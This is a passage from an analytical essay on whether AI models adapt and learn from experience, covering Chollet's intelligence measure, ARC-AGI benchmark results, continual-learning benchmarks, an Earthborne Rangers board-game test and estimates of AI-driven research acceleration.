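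Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that had stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right. This is close to Feldman's argument about rare cases, since details that look useless during training can prepare a learner for new cases.

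To see how the formula treats two equally skilled systems, suppose that the shortest adequate program for some accounting task is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 300 of these bits, and the training examples contain another 200. The remaining 500 are in neither place, so GD is 0.5. System A takes in the examples at once, which makes E 0.2. System B has to go through them nine times before it learns anything, and Chollet's measure counts the same information again each time, which makes E 1.8. If both end up equally good at the task, and ω and θ are both 1, then

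A: 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0,

B: 0.5 / (0.3 + 1.8) ≈ 0.24.

A is about four times as intelligent as B, although nobody could tell them apart by their work. A system that contained the whole program from the start would score zero, because the generalisation difficulty (GD) would be zero. An employer who needed only this task done would value all three equally.

Chollet accepts that adding more data is "certainly a fair strategy if one's end goal is skill on the task". Even a program that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any task for which developers can generate unlimited examples, including any video game. He thinks this approach fails when a system has to handle situations its developers did not plan for, as self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants must. His view implies that a system with little intelligence could still transform the economy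 if most of the work behind growth is predictable enough for developers to prepare the system for it in advance.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone knows how to measure generalisation. The puzzles are a practical substitute, but one of the weaknesses Chollet listed is that they do not quantify generalisation difficulty.

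### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows about three pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. For example, a red shape may slide until it touches a blue one, or a hole in a symmetrical pattern may be filled. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three tries at drawing the second one exactly. Chollet made 1,000 tasks, all different, and kept 200 of them private. The tasks contain no words or familiar pictures and assume only knowledge that he believes people are born with, such as that objects still exist when hidden.

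People find these tasks fairly easy. Every task was solved by at least one of three testers with high IQs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average time at about 30 seconds per task. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs competitions on the puzzles. The winner in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they improved on almost everything else. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent by training a network further on the examples in each puzzle before answering it.

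The breakthrough came in December 2024, when ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet thought o3 was really adapting to new tasks, although OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice tasks. Around the same time, ARC Prize concluded that a large fraction of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks were of little use for measuring general intelligence.

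ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules have several steps or depend on what a symbol means in a particular puzzle. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task was solvable. They took about five minutes per task on average. Reasoning models at first scored below 10 per cent, and the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24 per cent. A year later, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed 85 per cent on the private tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had scored 91.25 per cent.

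The competition entries run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write programs that might turn the first grid into the second, and run them on the examples. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In 2019, Chollet recommended a similar method, in which a solver generates candidate programs and tests them. He expected researchers to write the building blocks of these programs by hand, whereas Frieder's system gets its programs from a model trained on a great deal of code.

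### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

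The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)²,

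where a is the number of actions the AI takes and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. There is a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. Suppose that the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and that an agent takes 10 on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

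(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32 per cent.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computation it uses. The score is therefore one of the few direct comparisons of sample efficiency between people and models.

The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. The designers dropped any game that failed this test. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among the players who completed it, so it leaves out those who gave up. A typical attempt took seven or eight minutes.

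When the foundation released the games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. An agent would score 0.5 per cent if it finished only the first of five levels in every game and took nearly four times as many actions as a person. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent.

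Part of the problem was memory. In the official test, a model kept its replies and notes from one move to the next but lost the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and could condense a long history. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions.

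The foundation now publishes scores for both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with notes alone and 99.9 per cent when it kept its reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation observed that Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Faisal gives the scores of newer models as of December.

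| Model | Notes only | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The scores with retained reasoning seem the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The gap between the columns gives some support to Patel's complaint that notes are a poor substitute for experience. Astra chose what to write down, yet its notes left out things it needed. But Claude Fable 5.2 did much better with notes alone, so the loss may shrink as models get better at taking notes.

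Astra is efficient in its use of actions but not of money. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800. If that paid for one pass through the 55 private games the foundation uses to test commercial models, each game cost about $340. The human testers earned about $20 a game, including a $5 bonus for each game they solved.

### Whether a high score shows adaptation or practice

A model could do well on puzzles meant to be unfamiliar because it adapts quickly, or because it has practised on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* gives reasons to suspect that models had practised for the two earlier versions of the test. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model received grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, so it had evidently seen a good deal of ARC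 material in training.

Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent this kind of preparation. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the private ones are likely to resemble something the model has seen. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that this has probably happened with both earlier versions of the benchmark, perhaps by accident. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* cites related evidence from the company Poetiq, which noticed that many language models do significantly worse on partly private tasks than on public ones.

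Some systems also do surprisingly well with little knowledge beyond the puzzles themselves. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million weights that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks with a program that contains no neural network. It searches for short rules using built-in ideas about objects and shapes, and costs $0.000035 per task to run. These scores are far below the best, but they were competitive with leading entries in 2025. They fit the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

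ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence of adaptation. Even a player who had memorised many other games would have to learn how each new game works, and Astra did so in fewer actions than most of the people who succeeded. Luck doesn't explain this, because random play almost never completes a level. The private games are also deliberately different from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for.

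Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) announced 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 for a system it built around Claude Opus 5, but the foundation has released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation also found that software designed around a few games did not transfer reliably to others. One such system, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. Unlike such software, the setting that lets a model keep its reasoning contains no advice about games.

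Chollet's formula would measure how intelligent Astra is if anyone knew the value of P, the term for a model's prior knowledge. The benchmark counts only the actions a model takes in the game, so a model that has practised on a million similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen a game if both take the same number of actions. OpenAI has not published what Astra trained on. If Astra practised extensively on similar games, its intelligence under the formula would be much lower than its benchmark score suggests.

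This matters less for economic purposes, because practice can itself produce the ability to adapt. Raventós and colleagues found that a general method emerged from training on enough different tasks, and DeepMind's AdA learned to solve new problems within minutes after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, for example, adapts to the test games without changing its weights. It tries short series of actions, records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and saves useful scripts in files for later. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, partly because of earlier reinforcement learning on recordings of such attempts. A method like this could be useful in an office regardless of how the model acquired it.

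Astra also comes much closer than AdA did to passing Cotra's video-game test for efficient learning, because the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games vary far more than those of AdA's tasks. Cotra expected such a learner to be very expensive to train, but it is hard to say whether she was wrong without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra. A person can finish most of the games in a few minutes, so they don't test skills that take months to build.

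### Whether a low score limits what a model can do

Chollet and Patel argued about how much novelty matters economically in June 2024, when Chollet announced the first ARC Prize on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Chollet said that larger language models gain skill by storing more patterns and do not become more intelligent. Patel, who had not yet written his essays on learning at work, argued the opposite side. He asked what an ordinary programmer does in a day that a model with enough stored patterns could not do. If most jobs consist of recombining familiar patterns, a model might automate them without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. Chollet replied that even ordinary work keeps producing situations that training data do not cover, because the world changes.

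Within days, Greenblatt showed that a language model could get much further on the puzzles than people had assumed. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each task and selected those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a set of public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The result gave some support to both sides, because GPT-4o solved the tasks without any change to its weights, but the method depended on the kind of program search that Chollet had recommended, with the model supplying the guesses.

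Later events mostly support Patel on the narrow point that a model with a low ARC score can still do valuable work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, yet by the estimate Cotra cited, it could complete half of all software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

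These examples are less convincing because the low scores were not a good measure of adaptation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score probably understated its ability to adapt, since it did much better when it could keep its reasoning, and the official test did not let Opus 4.6 keep its reasoning either. Both models may have needed some fluid adaptation for their programming and mathematics, and may have had more of it than their official scores suggested. The examples therefore show that the benchmark was a poor predictor of usefulness, but they do not show that useful work requires no adaptation.

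Chollet warned in 2019 that nobody had established ARC's validity, meaning how well scores predict performance on anything else. He speculated that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but added that this might prove as mistaken as the 1970s hope that a chess program would explain human thought. The 76-million-weight network is a small example of the mistake he had in mind, because it solves a third of the puzzles and nobody would expect it to do office work. Astra can do much more than solve these puzzles, but its ARC score does not measure that. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

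The foundation no longer treats fast learning as a condition for large economic effects. *ARC-AGI-3* was published when every model scored below 1 per cent on its test, but it predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It says reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Where either is missing, someone has to pay to collect the knowledge or build the checker. This closely resembles the trade-off between central training and learning on the job. The biologist's macrophage example would meet neither condition.

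Chollet's remaining objection concerns invention. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that people can reason about subjects they know little about, whereas models cannot, and that machines which adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still well out of reach. If growth on the scale of the industrial revolution depends on such innovation, his objection still applies to transformative AI, though no longer to most office work. Recent AI proofs of famous conjectures cast doubt on this objection. According to Faisal, the foundation says the proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones.

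## Tests of whether AI agents improve with experience

A model can forget what it learned in an ARC-AGI-3 game once the game is over, but an employee has to remember what she learns for months and apply it to different work. Su (2026), in *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, asks why an AI agent, a model that works through tasks by using software tools, can solve a difficult coding problem and then struggle with everyday digital work. He thinks continual learning could turn general reasoning into reliable expertise about one workplace. In 2026 several groups tested how far agents can already do this by giving them related tasks one after another. The agents improved with experience, but usually by much less than the tasks allowed, and they often retained information that was wrong or out of date.

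### Where an agent can keep what it has learned

An agent can save experience in its weights or somewhere outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes this as

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e),

where θ is the weights, s is everything the agent has saved elsewhere, e is the latest experience and U is the procedure that learns from it. Most current agents leave θ fixed and change only s.

The simplest way to change s is to keep a full record of the agent's earlier tasks, which the model rereads before each new one. This loses no information, but the record keeps growing. If each bookkeeping job adds 20,000 tokens, the record fills a million-token input after 50 jobs. By then the model has read about 24.5 million tokens of old material, even if it reads the record only once per job. Providers can reduce the cost by caching text that hasn't changed, but the model may still overlook the one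 line it needs.

Written notes use far fewer tokens. A thousand tokens of notes, read before each of 50 jobs, add up to only 50,000 tokens. But the agent has to decide what to write before it knows what it will need for later jobs. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much worse with notes alone than with its reasoning retained, which shows how much a model can leave out. Notes can also preserve a mistake, which the agent then reads before every job.

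With retrieval, the agent keeps a large store of notes and searches it for the few that seem relevant. The store can grow without making the input longer, but the search may miss the right note or return one from a different kind of job. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 rounds of repairing computer code. When the agent retrieved only lessons from the same family of tasks, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a further 27 comparisons, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, which means the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning at all.

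Only a change to the weights alters the model itself. The model then needs no extra text as input, and it can learn habits that are hard to write down. This requires computation for training and a separate set of changed weights for each employer. Developers can keep that set small by freezing the main network and training only a few additional weights.

The best-known danger of this method is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys an old skill. *Continual Learning Exam* traces it to research from 1989. Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2, which the network produces with w₁ = w₂ = 1. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 3. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the slope of the error with respect to w₂ is zero when x₂ is zero. The network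 now gets the new task right but outputs 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

The network could have solved both tasks with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Gradient descent didn't find these weights because the new training included no example of the old task to push w₂ down. To prevent such forgetting, researchers can mix in old examples, penalise changes to weights that mattered before, train the network to keep giving its old answers, or add new weights for each task. These remedies require extra storage or computation, or make the network slower to learn new things.

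Agents that operate ordinary software often have to adapt, because applications keep changing their screens. According to *CGL*, a paper on training such agents, developers usually adapt them with imitation of good examples or reinforcement learning, but the agents forget old tasks and adapt slowly to new ones.

### How to measure what experience adds

A high score on the tenth task does not show that an agent learned anything from the first nine, because it might have done just as well without them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run the same agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start, and subtract:

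gain = reward with earlier experience − reward without it.

To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the most the agent could have gained:

normalised gain = (average with − average without) / (maximum − average without).

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does a similar subtraction for agents that work through five series of 100 tasks each and can write reusable skills for themselves after every task.

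Suppose an agent keeps one firm's books, and its tenth task is to enter a batch of invoices under the right ledger codes. It may look up at most 15 old entries. Its reward is the share of the 15 look-ups it didn't use, or zero if the codes are wrong. Without notes, it needs 12 look-ups to get the codes right and scores 3/15, or 0.2. With notes from the first nine tasks, it needs three and scores 0.8. The gain is 0.6, and the normalised gain is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

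A stronger model might guess most of the codes from the suppliers' names. It needs four look-ups without notes and three with them, so it scores 0.73 and 0.8 respectively. Both agents do the tenth task equally well, but the stronger one has a gain of only 0.07, or 0.25 when normalised, because the measure is meant to separate what an agent learned from what it could already do. But the firm has no reason to prefer the agent that learned more, so a forecast of economic effects needs to include the reward as well as the gain.

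The measure also detects harmful memories. Suppose the firm replaced one of its codes after the eighth task, but the agent's notes still give the old one. The agent enters the old code and scores zero, for a gain of −0.2.

The gain also doesn't show whether the agent understands the firm's rules. If the tenth batch comes from the same suppliers as the ninth, the agent can copy the old codes, and the gain will be the same as if it had worked out the rules. An invoice that covers both a repair and a new machine would be a better test of judgement. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test aimed at this problem, which checks whether a system can combine new facts with what it already knows and bring them up when they are only implicitly relevant.

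The gain on the tenth task also doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the agent may have needed all nine earlier tasks or learned everything from the first. Researchers can recover some of this information by plotting the gain on each task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which applies the idea to machine-learning experiments, separately measures how earlier work changes an agent's starting point, what it tries and its final result.

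The cost of keeping notes is also missing. If a look-up costs 10 cents, the notes save 90 cents on the tenth task. If the agent spent 20 cents on notes after each of the nine earlier tasks, the notes cost $1.80, twice what they save on the tenth task.

### What agents learn from a series of tasks

An agent can learn from a series of tasks only if the tasks have something in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built series in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary series, whose tasks may not overlap in this way. The tasks cover programming, research across many sources, and reasoning about language. Su is one of the paper's authors.

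The ordinary series hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. The controlled series distinguished them more clearly, mainly by how well they took in new information. On ordinary series and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Shu and colleagues had also built a memory system that filters out unreliable experiences before saving the rest.

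This makes it risky to conclude from an ordinary benchmark that agents cannot learn from experience, since there may have been little to learn. The controlled series could overstate the benefit of experience, because real jobs may offer fewer solutions that an agent can reuse so neatly. They show what a memory can do when the earlier work is relevant, while the ordinary series show roughly how often a memory hinders the agent when the earlier work is irrelevant.

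Asawa and colleagues based more of their tasks on recognisable jobs. Their benchmark has 301 tasks in six series. An agent fixes 19 bugs in one codebase, answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, makes 12 sales forecasts, estimates survival in 20 medical studies, plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses, and reads 90 scans of a radio band. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent cannot learn from general training. In the radio series, for example, a transmitter may go silent for a long time, and the agent has to remember that its channel is still taken.

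The table shows the gain for some of the systems Asawa and colleagues tested, and the cost of one run through all six series. Reward is scaled so that zero is the result for GPT-5.4 starting afresh on every task and 100 is the best possible result.

| Model and memory | Normalised gain | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in the input | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
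| GPT-5.4, retrieval (Mem0) | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in the input | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, updated playbook (ACE) | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems built to manage memory. It did work better than the notepads and the playbook, but retrieval with GPT-5.4 produced as large a gain as the full history, and the margins of error were six to nine points. The task series are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks, which favours keeping everything. A full record of a bookkeeper's work over a year would be much harder to fit into a model's input.

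The benchmark reports both how much an agent improves and how well it performs, because a large improvement can follow a poor start. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18 per cent but ended up barely above GPT-5.4 with no memory, so it must have started poorly and learned a good deal.

The best system learned most clearly in the sales and radio series, and gained very little from the codebase, poker or medical series. In the medical series, no system found the pattern that experts had confirmed was learnable, apparently because chance correlations misled the systems.

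The database series tests whether an agent can revise what it has learned. The tables have obscure names, and the database stores prices as whole cents for electronics but as dollars for other products. Halfway through, the test renames tables and reformats columns. A good learner should need fewer and fewer queries, notice the change and discard notes that no longer apply. Asawa and colleagues found that models instead kept relying on early, incorrect beliefs, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory systems added outdated facts and rules that had held only by chance.

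They also measured the gain on the first task after a change in conditions, where only older knowledge can help, separately from the gain on later tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most knowledge from before a change but was slower to take in new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first task after a change, so most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

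An agent can avoid some of these errors by checking a lesson before saving it. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system that inspects the agent's working environment while preparing its notes. On one database question, an agent without memory made seven queries and failed. It passed in nine queries with memory based only on past attempts, and in two with checked notes. On a hard spreadsheet task, the agent without memory made 96 tool calls and failed, while agents with memory passed in 11 calls, or in six with a checked map of the workbook. These cases are hand-picked, but in a test of 90 tasks across six settings, the checks raised the gain per dollar in five of the settings. Those figures exclude the cost of preparing the notes.

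Newer models might do better on these series. In October 2026 Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, still listed the same 12 systems on its *Continual Learning Bench* page, and the newest of them used models from the spring. The company was also still working on human scores for some of the tasks. Until those exist, it is hard to say whether 25 per cent of the possible gain is far below what a person would manage.

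*Continual Learning Exam* covers more jobs and somewhat newer models. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 job simulations with five levels each, such as a series of assignments for one financial analyst. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on data, methods and user preferences from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed 23.3 per cent of the simulations.

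These figures make the agent look weaker than it was. An agent that passed three-quarters of the levels it reached would finish (3/4)^5, or 24 per cent, of the simulations. It would clear

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5 ≈ 46 per cent

of all the levels, since one failure locks the rest. That is close to the actual result. The figures also say little about learning, because they don't come with a comparison against the same agent without its memory. The most direct evidence is the effect of feedback. When agents could see what was wrong with a failed submission and try once more, they cleared 5.3 percentage points more levels at the median.

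*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, measures how agents improve within a single task. Over about 38,000 hours of agents' work on 134 tasks, the average score followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time almost exactly, so each doubling of time in the middle range added a similar amount. But an agent that made unrelated attempts and kept the best one would also improve with time. A rising curve is therefore weaker evidence of learning than an experienced agent outscoring one that starts fresh.

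### Repeated play of an obscure board game

The clearest change between models in 2026 appeared in tests on *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played its opening section 10 or 30 times. Each game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, well below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

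Careless play shortens the day in the game, because injuries and obstacles remove cards from the player's deck and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, so their days were about half as long as the expert's. They also explored very little, spending at least half of their practice games on just one of the 32 broad types of deck.

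Learning was only part of the difficulty. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes later changes to the test and its results. The researchers now compare the better of a model's last two games, played after eight practice games, with the better of two games played without practice. By this measure, the July models had learned nothing or got worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had improved by five objectives in one setup of the test, and other leading models had improved by two or three. Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more, although their weights stay fixed.

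GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's October update. It did so by using one card that lets a player avoid most of the game's difficulties. The researchers then banned the card because they wanted to measure more than the discovery of a single trick. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the best human player had used the same card, and finding an unusually good tool is a valuable part of learning a job.

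In August, 13 people took the same test under similar conditions, for $30 an hour plus bonuses. After Astra's release, Epoch AI reported that leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person. It is harder to compare how much people and models learned, because the researchers measured people's progress from their first two games, which the players knew would not count, whereas a model without practice was told to score as highly as it could immediately. This could make people look like better learners than they are.

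Generality Labs, a firm that Epoch AI hired to audit the test in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of the long-term strategies they needed. It suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards this as part of the ability it wants to measure, but agreed that the test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. Unlike a good employee, who improves steadily, the agents made so little progress after ten games that the researchers dropped the 18-game runs in September.

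### Whether learning must never stop

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should keep learning for as long as it runs. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, describe their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" odd because, in his view, until recently nobody would have thought of learning as something that stops.

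Sutton and Javed's main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Suppose a very small model has room for only one rule about how clients pay, and two clients with opposite habits send invoices in alternating runs of 100. The best fixed rule is right half the time. A model that relearns the rule at every change, making two mistakes each time, is right 98 per cent of the time. A larger model could store both rules, but on their view the world always contains more clients than the model can store rules for.

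The same reasoning leads them to call synthetic data "a big mistake". A simulated workplace contains only what its builders thought to include, and this objection applies to all training in artificial environments. Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replacing a network's least useful units with fresh ones. The algorithm is mainly meant to preserve a network's ability to learn new things, so it is not clear that it would also protect old skills, though measuring which units are useful could help with both. The company's goal is a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

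The big world hypothesis seems right about the world, but it doesn't imply that the weights have to change. In the example of the two clients, a one-line note of whose invoices have arrived would work as well as relearning the rule. Developers can also retrain a model often. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a case in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from Claude Code, adds them to its training data and releases a new model every month. It accepts that this could produce very powerful programming agents, but denies that they could automate whole jobs. Retraining would improve the model's general understanding of the world, but its grasp of the current situation would still exist only while it processed its input.

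That is a good objection to relying on frequent retraining alone, but an agent can also keep notes on its current situation. Monthly training could teach it general lessons, including how to take better notes, while the notes supplied the local facts. The *Earthborne Rangers* results give this idea some support, because newer models learned more from practice than older ones even though their weights didn't change during play. The database results count against it, because an agent that doesn't give up a false belief can make its own notes a source of error.

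The combination would work least well for experience that is hard to write down and specific to one workplace, such as the biologist's skill at reading her own laboratory's slides. An agent could record which dots she corrected but might not be able to say what distinguishes them, and one laboratory's slides would barely affect a model trained for everyone. Updating the weights separately for each user is the obvious remedy, but Asawa and colleagues tested only methods that don't change the weights, and *Continual Learning Exam* also kept them frozen. These benchmarks therefore show the limits of notes and long inputs, but not whether Sutton's alternative would do better.

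## Evidence from AI research and mathematics

Research should be hard for a system that learned nearly everything in advance, because researchers look for things nobody knew when developers collected the training data. It is also the work that matters most to the forecasts, because Cotra concluded in 2022 that automating AI research could bring about transformative AI even if the models doing it learned slowly. By late 2026, OpenAI had measured how much of its own research could be done by agents, and AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

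### Tasks completed and research speed

In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. These figures come from OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which also gives success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

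These tasks were part of the company's real work, but staff chose which ones to give the agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if staff handed over harder tasks as the agents got better, and overstate it if staff had learned by October which tasks agents do well.

The share of tasks completed is also not a measure of how fast research goes. Suppose that each task takes a researcher three hours, that she spends 20 minutes describing it to an agent and checking the result, and that she does it herself if the agent fails. At October's success rate the average task takes her

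20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

instead of 180, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. If waiting for experiments takes up half the time behind an advance, as in the earlier example about computing power, the advance arrives only 1.2 times as fast.

| Agents' success rate | Her time per task | Her speed | Speed of an advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 159 minutes | 1.1 times | 1.06 times |
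| 46% (October) | 117 minutes | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 79% (monitoring runs) | 58 minutes | 3.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 9 times | 1.8 times |

The calculation leaves out work that nobody would have done without agents, and there may be a lot of it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. This overstates the cost, because the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but it suggests that the agents do much more than an occasional afternoon's work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown when the company published an earlier account in September. Its leaders evidently take the acceleration seriously, but that doesn't show how large it is.

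### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, tests how well AI decides what to try next in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Counts of short tasks mostly miss this ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the model's own programming skill had little effect on the results. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation. The efficiency of AI on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

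This is the closest thing to a test of sample efficiency in research, because researchers gain experience through experiments, which use computation. The result is also relevant to the objection that a shortage of computing power would limit any speed-up. If experiments in the example above used 2.3 times less computation, the time spent waiting for them would fall from half the original total to about a fifth. An advance would then arrive 1.4 times as fast with no other help from AI, and 4.6 times as fast if AI did everything else instantly.

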